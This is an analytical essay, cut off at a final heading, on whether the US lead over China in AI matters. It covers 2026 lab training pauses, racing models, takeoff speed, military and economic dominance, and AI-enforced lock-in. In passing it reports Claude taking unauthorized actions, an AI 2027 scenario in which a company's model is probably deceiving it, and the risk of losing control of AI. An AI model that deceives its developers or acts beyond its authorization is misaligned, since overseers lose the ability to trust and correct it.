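Anthropic didn't take full advantage of OpenAI's first pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) presented the two companies as diverging, because Anthropic had just insisted its safeguards were good enough to carry on. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had slowed some of its own training (Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026)). When both companies slow down for similar reasons, neither loses much ground to the other.

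Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Liu notes that some commentators suspected the pauses were marketing, or an excuse for a training run that had gone badly. If some of the pauses were partly for show, we can learn even less from the events of 2026 about what would be lost in a real slowdown.

### Does caution slow American companies more than Chinese ones?

Dylan Patel argues that the regulation American laboratories ask for slows them much more than it slows China's open models. As examples, he says that OpenAI had not released Astra and had stopped training for two weeks, and that Anthropic was holding back a model widely believed to be the next version of Mythos. He adds that the laboratories were only withholding their best work, not falling behind technically.

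Patel must have said this between 18 August, when OpenAI announced the pause, and 3 September, when it released Astra. His first two examples were out of date within about two weeks, and Anthropic released a new generation of models in November. None of his three examples was clearly a case of regulation, since OpenAI and Anthropic made at least most of these decisions themselves. But the second pause and the cancelled release continued the pattern after he spoke. In November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

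The more lasting part of Patel's argument is that a company that holds back its best model earns less per megawatt and can afford less new compute. Suppose a company serves customers with 400 megawatts and earns $50 million a year per megawatt. If holding back a model cuts this to $40 million for three months, the company loses $1 billion. At $13 million a megawatt, it could have used that money to rent 77 megawatts for a year, or 5% of the roughly 1,540 it could otherwise have had. By Alexander's conversion, this loss would shorten its lead by one to two weeks, and a year of holding back would shorten it by one to two months.

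Holding back models also gives Chinese laboratories less to learn from. Patel suggests that if AI begins to speed up its own development, a company like Anthropic might withhold its best model for six months, partly for safety and partly to stay ahead of competitors. That could slow China too, though the effect would shrink as Chinese laboratories relied more on their own research.

### How much safety can a lead buy?

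In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled how much safety competing teams would choose. Each team picks a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI will be safe. Safety slows the team down, so its final score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 1, a team thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

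If two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ, the leader can slow down to some extent without losing its lead. When the leader chooses a safety level *s*, the other team can overtake only by choosing a level below *s* − Δ, so it can expect at most *s* − Δ from winning. If it accepts second place, it gets (1 − *e*) × *s*. It prefers second place as long as *s* is no more than Δ ÷ *e*, so the leader can choose any safety level up to Δ ÷ *e* without being overtaken.

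Suppose full safety would require a year of delay. Then a seven-month lead is a Δ of 0.58, and the chance of a safe outcome is as follows.

| Lead | If *e* = 1 | If *e* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 17% | 24% |
| 4 months | 33% | 48% |
| 7 months | 58% | 83% |
| 12 months | 100% | 100% |

A leader can therefore slow down alone without losing, up to a limit that depends on its lead and on how much its rival hates to come second. This is one reason some people who worry about AI safety also want a large American lead. But if making AI safe takes three years, a seven-month lead provides only a fifth of the necessary time at *e* = 1.

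Armstrong and his colleagues also found that more teams and more enmity between them can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. Teams also take more risks when they know more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows a rival is just behind has a reason to cut corners. Frequent public rankings of AI models may encourage this risk-taking.

In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025, a fictional American company uses its lead in this way. It discovers that its most advanced AI is probably deceiving it, so it goes back to an older model and builds new ones whose reasoning humans can read. Meanwhile, the government gives the company much of its American competitors' computing power, which makes up for some of the lost time and helps it stay ahead of China. The group presented this ending as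 a possible story and not as a recommendation.

The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that a long wait is dangerous. There are good reasons to think so if only one side waits. China's chip supply would grow every year, more countries and companies would become able to build advanced AI, and someone would eventually resume with much more hardware than anyone has today. Progress might then be more sudden than if nobody had paused. This is a much stronger argument against waiting five years than five months, because very little of this can happen in five months.

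Opponents of racing think that countries misjudge their own interests when they try to build advanced AI first. They argue that racing leaves less time for safety research and could frighten a nuclear-armed rival into doing something desperate, and that the winner may not be able to dominate the loser. A rough calculation shows what this disagreement depends on. Suppose that racing gives the United States a 90% chance of leading and a 50% chance of disaster, and that slowing down would lower these figures to 60% and 30%. The 50% figure is Paul Christiano's estimate for developers that move as fast as they can, while the 60% and 30% figures are invented.

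With the same values as in the racing model, racing is worth 0.5 × (1 − 0.1*e*) and slowing down is worth 0.7 × (1 − 0.4*e*). Slowing down is better unless *e* is above 0.87, so racing makes sense only for someone who thinks a Chinese victory would be almost as bad as a disaster. But if slowing down reduced the risk of disaster only to 45%, racing would be better for any *e* above about 0.29. The choice depends at least as much on whether the extra time would make AI safer as on how bad it would be to lose.

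### Is China racing?

Patel thinks China will only accelerate. But Alexander describes a Chinese strategy that some observers call "fast follow". China expects to need about ten years to catch up in chips, and in the meantime it accepts models a year or two behind. It hopes to win by using AI more widely in factories, robots and weapons. Alexander thinks most Chinese leaders don't really believe in superintelligence, or they wouldn't be so relaxed about such a gap.

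China's spending and trade policy fit this description fairly well. Its companies spend a much smaller share of GDP on AI than American ones do, and officials discouraged purchases of Nvidia's H20 chip. A government that expected superintelligence in 2027 would probably have taken every chip it could get. China also heavily subsidizes its chip factories, which suggests that it is preparing for a long contest.

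Moonshot also showed signs of caution when it deliberately weakened the hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alexander points out that China is having its own debate about whether it can put safety first without losing to America, so each country may be using the other as a reason to hurry.

If China is mostly following, an American slowdown would slow China too, and *r* would fall below 1. But Alexander wrote in 2025, before AI began to speed up research at Anthropic. Chinese leaders could change their minds quickly after a visible American breakthrough, and if they noticed a pause, they might see it as a chance to get ahead.

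### Slowing down together

If both sides slow down equally, *q* equals *r*, and the lead doesn't change however long the slowdown lasts. This is why most people who want a long pause want a joint one. Even the campaign group Pause AI mainly asks for an international treaty that includes China.

In late July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, including some chief executives and chief scientists, signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked Washington to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The number of signatures rose to 1,224 by the following day, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

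OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, later wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). OpenAI supports shared national and international standards on when development should slow or stop (Lehane, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, 2026). Anthropic wants a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing" as soon as possible.

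Both companies slowed down without rules that also bound their rivals, though they have an obvious interest in such rules. Altman said that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime", as quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026).

Verification is the hardest part. An analyst quoted in The Statesman's *Anthropic reveals 80% of its code is now written by Claude* said that scattered computing resources and research on algorithms are far harder to track than nuclear facilities. Large data centres are easier to find than algorithms because they need a lot of power and specialised chips. Location tags could help inspectors count those chips. A small group of researchers looking for more efficient methods would be much harder to detect.

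Inspectors have to catch cheating before the lead runs out. Suppose the United States and China agree to stop, but China secretly continues at full speed. If the United States needs two months to find out and one more to restart, it loses three months. It would still be ahead if it started with a lead of seven months, and narrowly with 4.5, but not with two. A secret project would probably run below full speed, because it could use only the chips China managed to hide. A joint slowdown is therefore less risky for the United States while China is short of chips.

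China would also have reasons to be wary of a freeze, which would hold it in second place and leave it further behind if America cheated. It might still accept one if the alternative were an American intelligence explosion, but it would have less reason to agree if it expected to catch up in the 2030s anyway.

The United States and China have started to talk about AI safety but not about slowing down. Condon reports that President Trump and President Xi agreed in September to share information on the dangers of AI and coordinate efforts to keep it safe. Afterwards Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was leading China by a lot and meant to keep it that way.

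They met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China, in its account of the meeting, called for AI to remain "always under human control" (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America (2026) found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks. A channel for sharing information could later help the two sides verify a slowdown, but so far neither has offered to limit how fast it trains new models.

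## Would arriving first give a lasting advantage?

A seven-month lead is worth little if the rival reaches the same point seven months later. For the lead to become dominance, the leader's AI must improve itself so quickly that rivals can't keep up, and the leader must turn the better AI into military or economic power before rivals copy or steal it.

### How fast AI could improve AI

Forethought's three feedback loops run at very different speeds. In the software loop, AI finds better training methods, which produce more capable AI from the same chips, and that AI then does better research. Nobody has to build anything, so a company can use a new method within days or weeks. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, cites an estimate that better software has recently doubled the effective computing power of a given stock of chips about every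 six months. Automating research might shorten the doubling time to one or two months.

The chip design loop is slower because after AI designs a better chip, a factory needs months to make it. Nvidia currently releases about one generation a year. Chip production is the slowest loop, because it takes 2.5 to 6.5 years to build a chip factory and 1.25 to 5.5 years to build a data centre. Robots might greatly shorten those times. Forethought guesses that soon after AGI arrives, the world's stock of machines and buildings could double about once a year.

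A seven-month lead gives a much larger advantage in software than in factories. If software efficiency doubles every six months, the leader's software is 2.2 times as efficient as the follower's. If it doubles every month, the ratio is 128. If the number of factories doubles every year, the leader would have only 1.5 times as many.

The software loop becomes an explosion only if each doubling of software efficiency takes less time than the one before. Better AI speeds up research, but the easy ideas run out and experiments need compute. In the table, the leader automates research seven months before its rival. Each side's first doubling takes two months, and each later doubling takes 20% less time than the one before, the same time, or 20% more (the 20% is invented). The table lists how many times more efficient the leader's software is than its rival's.

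| Each new doubling takes | Month 7, when the rival automates research | Month 9 | Month 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% less time | 42 | 640 | Both at the limit |
| The same time | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| 20% more time | 7.5 | 5.7 | 2.4 |

If each doubling keeps taking less time than the last, the time per doubling would reach zero in month 10, so the leader must hit some physical limit before then. The rival hits the same limit seven months later. Even a true explosion would therefore give only a temporary lead in software, and the leader would have a few months to turn it into a lasting advantage.

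### Why early arrival goes with fast takeoff

*Takeoff* is the period of progress after AI automates AI research. Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?* gives two reasons to expect a faster takeoff if AI arrives early. First, an early takeoff would probably be driven mostly by the quick software loop, in which AI improves AI software. Second, if each improvement in AI is difficult, expensive or slow, AI will arrive later and progress after that will also be slower.

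That would make an early lead more valuable, but the link between early arrival and fast takeoff could be weaker than Forethought expects. The world will have far more chips in 2045, and AI that suddenly learned to do research could run on all of them at once. A late arrival would then also bring a fast takeoff, especially if the missing piece were a single idea rather than a long series of small improvements.

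### Turning better AI into military power

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the military case for a lasting advantage in the 2024 essay series Situational Awareness. He compares a lead in superintelligence to the American-led coalition's 20-to-30-year lead over Iraq in military technology during the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, yet the ground war lasted only 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

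Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten times the normal pace, a lead of two to three years becomes a technological gap of 20 to 30 years, as large as the one in the Gulf War. A seven-month lead becomes a gap of about six years, which is useful but much less decisive. He thinks a lead of months could still be decisive in a very rapid intelligence explosion, because the first superintelligence might disable a rival's forces by hacking them before anyone had built new weapons.

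But China and Russia, unlike Iraq, have nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner argues that better sensors could find their submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage them, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every missile. In a paper on AI and international security, OpenAI says the features of AI most likely to affect security between countries include levels of capability that could overturn deterrence.

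An attacker would have almost no room for error. China has roughly 600 warheads. If an attack had a 99% chance of destroying each one, six would survive on average. Even at 99.9%, there would be a 45% chance that at least one survived, assuming each warhead's fate is independent of the others. A hack of China's command system might disable all of them at once, but the attacker couldn't rehearse it on the real system and would risk its own cities if the hack failed.

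The rival would also have time to react. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander imagines Russia hearing that America will have nuclear weapons next year. Russia could surrender or make a desperate attempt to destroy the American programme. A country that already has nuclear weapons could also threaten the leader's data centres, or prepare to launch its missiles at the first sign of an attack. Disarming a nuclear power would probably take a much larger gap than the one behind Iraq's defeat, or a breakthrough that the rival didn't see coming.

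### Outgrowing everyone else

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) describes how a leader could become dominant through economic growth, without attacking anyone. Two economies that grow at the same steady rate stay the same size relative to each other. But if AI and robots can do all the work, a country can use its output to build more of them, which produce more output. Its growth rate then rises with the size of its economy, so the larger economy also grows faster.

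To illustrate how one economy's lead can widen, Forethought uses the equation Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is an economy's starting size, t is time and k is a constant. If one economy starts at 60 and another at 40, the larger is 6 times the size of the smaller once it has grown tenfold. When it has grown a hundredfold, it is 51 times the size.

The equation treats each country as self-contained. With trade, a country that makes up 25% of the world economy can't outgrow the other 75%, because the others can trade with each other and grow faster as a bloc. The leader needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest. Forethought thinks the United States could reach that share. Britain's share of world GDP rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a similar rise in American output relative to the rest of the world's would take the American share from about 25%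 to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

Forethought is fairly convinced by one objection to a lasting advantage, that followers can copy the leader. The leader has to discover each technology, while followers can buy the product, take it apart, hire the engineers or train their own models on the leader's model outputs. Most of the world's factories and workers are also outside the United States. American AI companies would earn the most by using their AI to tell German workers, for example, how to build robots in German factories, and the robots would then be in Germany. Several American companies would compete to sell this advice.

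To stop the technology from spreading, the government would have to block many profitable sales, including sales to friendly democracies. Forethought therefore concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology to itself. It thinks this would most likely happen through an alliance that excludes authoritarian countries, since export controls on chips are already a step in that direction. A small group that seized power in the United States might also try it.

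A leader that outgrew the rest of the world would still stop growing once it reached the limits of technology, and the others would eventually catch up. But less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, and a country that claimed most of the rest while it was ahead could keep that advantage permanently. It is unclear whether a country with 60% of world output could take much more than 60% of the solar system, and rivals would have strong reasons to resist.

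A single company would find this much harder. Forethought imagines a company with a monopoly on frontier AI and $1 trillion of robots and factories, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion of physical capital. The company's physical capital would have to double nine times to exceed the rest of the world's. If rivals caught up in AI after nine months, it would have to double every month to get there first. At one doubling a year, it would take about nine years.

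### When a lead grows by itself

Sytsma's RAND report turns this dispute into a model of a leader and a follower. The model tracks the gap between them in the quality of their AI, in how widely they use it and in how much hardware they have. When hardware is plentiful, two equations do most of the work:

- yearly change in the quality gap = *a* × quality gap + *β* × usage gap
- yearly change in the usage gap = *ρ* × quality gap + *b* × usage gap

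*β* is how much a country learns from using AI, and *ρ* is how much its use of AI rises as the AI improves. *a* and *b* are how each gap would change on its own. If *a* is −0.2, the follower closes about a fifth of the quality gap each year by copying. If *a* is positive, the gap grows faster as it gets larger, which is how the model represents an intelligence explosion.

A lead can also grow without an explosion. When *a* and *b* are both negative, the gaps widen if *β* × *ρ* is greater than *a* × *b*. In one of Sytsma's examples, *a* and *b* are each −0.2, and *β* and *ρ* are each 0.9. The product of the forces that widen the gaps is 0.81, and the product of those that close them is only 0.04, so the lead grows even though the leader's technology leaks quickly. In another example, AI research stalls, *β* × *ρ* is 0.005 and *a* × *b* is 0.0625, so the lead fades.

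Nobody knows the real parameter values, so Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with randomly chosen ones. The leader started 3, 6, 12 or 24 months ahead. In about 80% of runs the gap kept growing, whatever the length of the head start. A longer head start mainly made the result more extreme. When investment adjusted quickly, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years in 46% of runs with a 3-month head start and 62% with a 24-month one.

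These percentages depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they shouldn't be read as forecasts. Sytsma drew *a* evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, so about five-eighths of the runs contained an intelligence explosion by assumption. The ranges also favour the leader in the other runs, because the average value of *β* × *ρ* was 0.25, while *a* × *b* could never exceed about 0.11 when both were negative. Someone who expects AI to spread like earlier technologies would choose quite different ranges.

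Of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 96% included an explosion, and those took about ten years on average to get there. Sytsma also tested letting the follower restrict the leader's access to chips and supply chains once the leader was five times richer. The toughest restrictions prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of the cases without an explosion but in only 12% of the cases with one. A slow takeoff therefore leaves followers time to respond even after they have fallen well behind.

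### Technologies that nobody won

Scott Alexander argued in *Most Technologies Aren't Races* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) that almost no important technology has had a winner in the sense people now mean. Thomas Edison got rich from electricity and Henry Ford from cars, but neither changed the balance of power, and every developed country now has both technologies. Even most military inventions work this way. When America built stealth bombers, its rivals had slightly less stealthy planes. Nuclear weapons were an exception because a country either had them or didn't.

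Alexander thought that unless AI improved itself very suddenly, it would be like the stealth bomber, in that a country two years behind would have somewhat worse AI and could catch up by stealing the better kind. He doubted that such sudden improvement was likely while compute limited progress. If it did happen, he thought the winner would probably lose control of its AI because there would be no time to test each version before the next arrived.

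That was before AI began to speed up AI research noticeably. METR estimates that Anthropic is moving at about twice its historical rate, which makes some feedback hard to deny, though a doubling is far smaller than the overnight leap Alexander had in mind. His view has also shifted. He helped write *AI 2027*, and his later essay compares superintelligence with the American nuclear monopoly.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in GZERO Media's *Winning the AI race isn't about who invented it first* that national power depends less on who invents a technology first than on who can spread it across a whole economy. This can take decades. American power stations began selling electricity in 1882, but factories didn't get half of their mechanical power from electric motors until about 1920, because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. A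 country that adopted electricity six months late could easily have overtaken an earlier adopter that was slow to rebuild its factories.

If AI spreads in the same way, China's effort to put it into factories and robots could matter more than America's lead at the frontier. But Ding's cases are technologies that spread slowly because too few people had the skills to use them. Sufficiently advanced AI could supply those skills itself, so adoption would probably take years instead of decades. That is still much longer than America's current lead, because adoption would also require machines, permits and willing customers.

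An article in War on the Rocks sorts American strategists into sprinters, who think human-level AI is imminent, marathoners, who expect AI to spread one sector at a time, and sceptics, who see another dot-com bubble. Much of their disagreement is about takeoff speed. If AI can go from slightly better to overwhelmingly better before a rival can copy it, then a lead of a few months decides the outcome and the sprinters are right. If copying is quicker, the leader's AI stays only somewhat better, and the outcome depends on how well each country uses AI.

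### The atomic bomb

The history of the atomic bomb is relevant to when advanced AI arrives as well as to the value of being first. In 1934, Enrico Fermi's group in Rome fired neutrons at uranium and almost certainly split some of its atoms, but thought they had made new, heavier elements. The German chemist Ida Noddack suggested that the nucleus might have broken apart, but few people took her seriously. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann didn't find the evidence for fission until December 1938, in Berlin.

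Some people argue that an earlier discovery of fission could have let Germany build the bomb first. The United States needed six years and seven months to get from the discovery of fission to its first bomb test in July 1945. If fission had been discovered in the summer of 1934, the same interval would have ended in early 1941, before the United States entered the war. In the mid-1930s Germany was rearming, while the United States was in a depression and wanted to stay out of European conflicts.

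The argument is plausible but far from certain. Germany began dismissing its Jewish scientists in 1933, and Britain and France had excellent physicists of their own. The bomb also cost America about $2 billion, which no government was likely to spend in peacetime on an unproven idea. The historian Mark Walker found that German army officials concluded in 1942 that a bomb would come too late to affect the war. Several extra years might have changed that judgement. We can't say that Germany would have won, but an earlier date would have made an American victory less certain.

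America's monopoly then lasted just over four years, until the Soviet test of August 1949. Some people wanted to use the advantage while it existed, including the mathematician John von Neumann, who favoured a first strike. Alexander calls that logic sound, arguing that a country with nuclear weapons automatically beats one without them. The small size of the American arsenal makes this doubtful. The historian David Alan Rosenberg counts 13 bombs in the middle of 1947 and 50 a year later, none of them assembled. The Soviet Union had just survived a war that killed about 27 million of its people. In 1948 it blockaded West Berlin, apparently without much fear of a nuclear attack.

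The United States had the atomic bomb long before it had enough bombs to dominate anyone, and by the time it had hundreds, its monopoly was over. Soviet espionage shortened the monopoly by only a year or two, according to an estimate by David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb.

AI could differ from the bomb in both respects. Unlike a bomb, AI could help to design better versions of itself, so four years of monopoly might open up a far larger gap. But a thief who copies a trained model gets a working system, and with enough chips could start using it almost at once. The Soviet Union stole plans for the bomb but still had to build reactors and produce its own plutonium.

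### Britain's long lead

Britain led the world in industry for about a century, but its lead grew slowly and then disappeared. The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated that its share of world manufacturing rose from 2% in 1750 to 23% in 1880, then fell to 14% by 1913. The United States had overtaken Britain by 1900.

Britain tried to keep its technology at home. It banned skilled workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricted exports of machinery until 1843, but technology got out from the start. Samuel Slater, who had learned the cotton trade in an English mill, memorized the designs, sailed to America in 1789 and was soon building spinning machines in Rhode Island.

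Historians disagree about why Britain still stayed ahead for so long. Ding told ChinaTalk that the fast-growing cotton industry gets too much attention, and that Britain pulled ahead of France and the Netherlands because iron machinery spread gradually through its whole economy. The economic historian Robert Allen puts more weight on prices. Early British machines saved labour but burned a lot of coal, so they paid for themselves only where wages were high and coal was cheap. Other countries adopted them once engineers had made them more efficient.

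If Allen is right, Britain kept its lead partly because its rivals didn't yet want the technology. Britain's lead is therefore a poor guide to AI, which China wants very much. Ding's explanation applies better to AI, but it concerns how countries use a technology over decades, so we can learn little from it about a sudden explosion in AI capabilities.

Britain also turned its lead into power. Its steamships helped it defeat China in the First Opium War of 1839–42, and it built the largest empire in the world. But it never came close to ruling every other industrial power, because it didn't grow quickly enough. A country that grows one percentage point faster than its rivals for a century ends up only 2.7 times larger relative to them. To reach Sytsma's hundredfold gap in 20 years, a country would have to grow about 26 points faster, which only an economy that ran largely on AI and robots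 could do.

### How many months would matter?

The Gulf War gives a rough way to estimate this. The technological gap, in ordinary years, is the lead multiplied by how many times faster military technology is advancing than normal. The medium case below uses Aschenbrenner's century of progress in a decade, and the other two speeds are illustrative.

| Takeoff | Speed of military progress | What a 7-month lead is worth | Lead needed for a 20-year gap |
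|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 30 times normal | 17.5 years | 8 months |
| Medium | 10 times normal | 6 years | 24 months |
| Slow | 3 times normal | 2 years | 80 months |

In a fast takeoff, a lead of six to twelve months could be enough to dominate a country without nuclear weapons. The leader would probably need a longer lead to dominate a nuclear power. If it had to be 40 years ahead in military progress instead of 20, the required lead would double to 16 months, about twice America's usual lead over China. A one-month lead, roughly what has separated OpenAI and Anthropic for much of 2026, would amount to only two and a half years of military progress.

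The fast case also assumes that factories can keep up with research, which is doubtful in the first year. New drone and interceptor designs don't help win wars until factories have built them in large numbers. A lead of a few months would therefore help mostly with hacking and other activities that need only software. If a rival stole the model two months after the leader built it and had enough chips to run it, the 17.5-year gap would shrink to five years.

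In a medium takeoff, the leader would need a lead of about two years to gain a lasting advantage, or longer against a nuclear power. Today's American lead would bring better weapons and a strong position in negotiations, but rivals could still defend themselves. The leader could extend its lead to two years only by slowing its rivals, for example through tighter chip controls and much better security.

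In a slow takeoff, a lead of a few months hardly matters. The leader would have to stay ahead for nearly seven years, longer than America's nuclear monopoly lasted, and competitors would have time to copy its AI, build their own chips and form alliances. The country that used AI most widely could then end up stronger than the one that built it first.

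## Does it matter in the long run which country or company leads?

Suppose one country turns an early lead into dominance. Which country it is will still matter centuries later only if it can make its choices last and another country in the lead would have chosen differently. Past rulers couldn't make their choices last very long because they died, their successors changed course, and the people they relied on sometimes refused orders. Advanced AI could weaken all of these limits.

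### How a leader could leave a lasting mark

The leading country or company would shape the long run most directly through the values that developers train into its AI systems. China's 2023 rules require public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and not to generate content that incites subversion. In its published constitution for Claude, Anthropic tells the models to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic itself asks. Such rules have modest effects while AI mostly answers questions and writes code. If AI systems come to run ministries and police forces, the same rules would affect how a state governs.

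A leader could also control the institutions that enforce its decisions. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a regime could secure permanent loyalty much more easily from AI supporters than from human ones. They add that advanced AI might let a country make promises or threats that it can't take back, such as a commitment to retaliate against a nuclear attack even at great cost to itself.

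The leader could set rules for everyone else. Situational Awareness bases its model on the nuclear order, in which the United States offered help with peaceful nuclear technology to countries that agreed not to build bombs. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described a similar bargain for AI, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Under this bargain, allied countries would build AI quickly and restrict their rivals' access to chips. Authoritarian countries could share in the economic benefits if they became liberal democracies, and would otherwise face a superior military. If China led, it would presumably offer different terms.

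### When would a settlement become permanent?

*AGI and Lock-in*, a report by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, defines a feature of the world as locked in at a given time if its long-run form was notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards. A locked-in feature can still change. The philosopher William MacAskill quotes this definition in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) and uses the United States and China as an example. Whichever country became the hegemon (a power that dominates all others), its system of government might later change a great deal, but which of the two it was could still alter what we should expect of the far future.

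MacAskill summarises how a hegemon could enforce a constitution indefinitely. It would train an AGI to understand the constitution and have the goal of enforcing it. It would also build all police and military AI to obey the constitution and to stop anyone from making AI that doesn't. The hegemon would store copies of the AGI in several places so that no single attack could destroy them all. As the working systems learned and changed, the hegemon would reload the original AGI to check whether they had drifted from it. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what the American Constitution means.

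The first step requires developers to give an AI a complicated goal and be sure that the AI has adopted it, which nobody can do yet. The other steps don't strictly require a hegemon. A country could lock in a constitution within its own borders, and two countries could bind each other with a treaty if each could inspect the other's AI systems.

Rulers also don't need permanent control at the start. If they are secure for 10 years, they could use that time to secure the next 20, and then the next 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Whether it works depends on how quickly the risk of losing power falls, as the invented figures below illustrate. Each period is twice as long as the one before, so ten periods take 10,230 years.

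| Chance of losing power in each period | Still in power after ten periods | Still in power in the very long run |
|---|---|---|
| 10% every time | 35% | 0% |
| 10% at first, then half as much each time | 81% | 81% |

In the first row, the risk per year roughly halves from one period to the next because the periods double in length, but the ruler still loses power eventually. Permanent control requires the yearly risk to fall faster than that, and no past government has managed this for long.

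MacAskill gives several reasons why a regime might now be able to hold power indefinitely. If Stalin had been able to copy his mind in the 1950s, he could have lived on and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Future rulers might also design the preferences of the next generation so that it supports the regime without surveillance. New technology might stop disrupting governments once people have discovered nearly everything there is to discover. And if star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever claims them first could keep them.

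He expects events this century to settle about a third of the uncertainty (measured as variance) about how valuable the future will be, mostly in ways other than extinction or AI takeover. This figure is a judgement, but even a much smaller share would be a lot for one century.

### Why some people want democracies to lead

Anthropic argues that the need for human enforcers has always limited authoritarian rule, and that powerful AI may remove this limit. In October 1989, East German security forces did not shoot at a huge protest in Leipzig, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later. But the limit has often failed. In May 1989, the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing, and the army went in under other commanders.

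Surveillance has needed many people too. East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time staff in 1989, or one for every 180 citizens. China would need nearly 8 million to match that ratio. If one Nvidia H100 chip could eventually do the work of about four people, as estimated earlier, China would need 1.9 million chips instead, roughly twice what Huawei will produce this year. The United States would need about 450,000, or 2% of Nvidia's output in 2026. Getting enough chips would therefore not be a serious obstacle for either government within a few years.

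In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner describes a possible dictatorship in which AI loyal to the dictator could assess every citizen for dissent with near-perfect lie detection, and robot soldiers and police would never join a coup or a revolt. He favors American leadership because, he says, he doesn't know what the right values are and so prefers a system that permits experiments and corrects its errors.

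This argument is stronger than a simple preference for one's own side. If people today are wrong about something important, as their ancestors were about slavery, a society with open debate has a better chance of finding out. MacAskill similarly worries that a dictator would never have to face opposing views. He also suggests that the American founders' influence may last an extremely long time if the United States leads and builds AI-enforced institutions on the liberal ideas in its Constitution.

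### How much worse would a Chinese lead be?

The essay *How good would a CCP dominated AI future be* considers the question from a mostly utilitarian point of view. Its author expects average welfare under a permanent Chinese Communist Party (CCP) government to be fairly high. A party that knew nobody could overthrow it might have less reason to punish speech, and superintelligent planners would probably avoid disasters like the Great Leap Forward. But the author concedes that entrenched authoritarian governments have rarely relaxed their control.

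The author still prefers an American lead, because the best futures may depend on moral ideas nobody has had yet, and liberal societies seem better at producing them. Taiwan shares much of China's cultural heritage but scores far better on liberalism and pluralism, so the author attributes China's lower scores to its system of government, not its culture. If the future is enormous, the gap between a fairly good one and an excellent one could be too.

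Others question whether the United States would do better. In the forum debate *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, one participant expects China to share the wealth from AI more equally, since American wages have stagnated while the richest gained. Another replies that President Xi opposes what he calls "welfarism", and that American politics could change quickly if AI put most people out of work. A third points out that the realistic choice is more often whether Chinese AGI arrives 3–6 or 6–12 months after American AGI, and rarely whether AGI is American or Chinese.

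*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* makes a different objection, that whether a government is autocratic mainly affects its own people, while other countries should ask whether it is aggressive abroad. That distinction works well as long as several powers remain. If one country came to dominate the rest, how it treats its own citizens would be the best available guide to how it would treat everyone.

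*From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compared AI systems under different kinds of government. It found that the features that enable authoritarian practices, such as merging large databases and weak oversight, didn't correspond to the type of government or require advanced AI. This suggests that democracies already build some of the same tools, though it doesn't show that they use them equally harshly. In Xinjiang, Chinese security agencies have combined facial recognition, biometric records and monitoring of communications on a scale that Anthropic says human staff couldn't achieve alone.

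*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long term, because it crosses borders, behaves in ways its makers didn't intend and leaves more citizens unemployed and angry. This is plausible if a government's AI is unreliable, but much less so if the government has learned to control AI and can use it to police the unemployed.

### What the Chinese government says it wants

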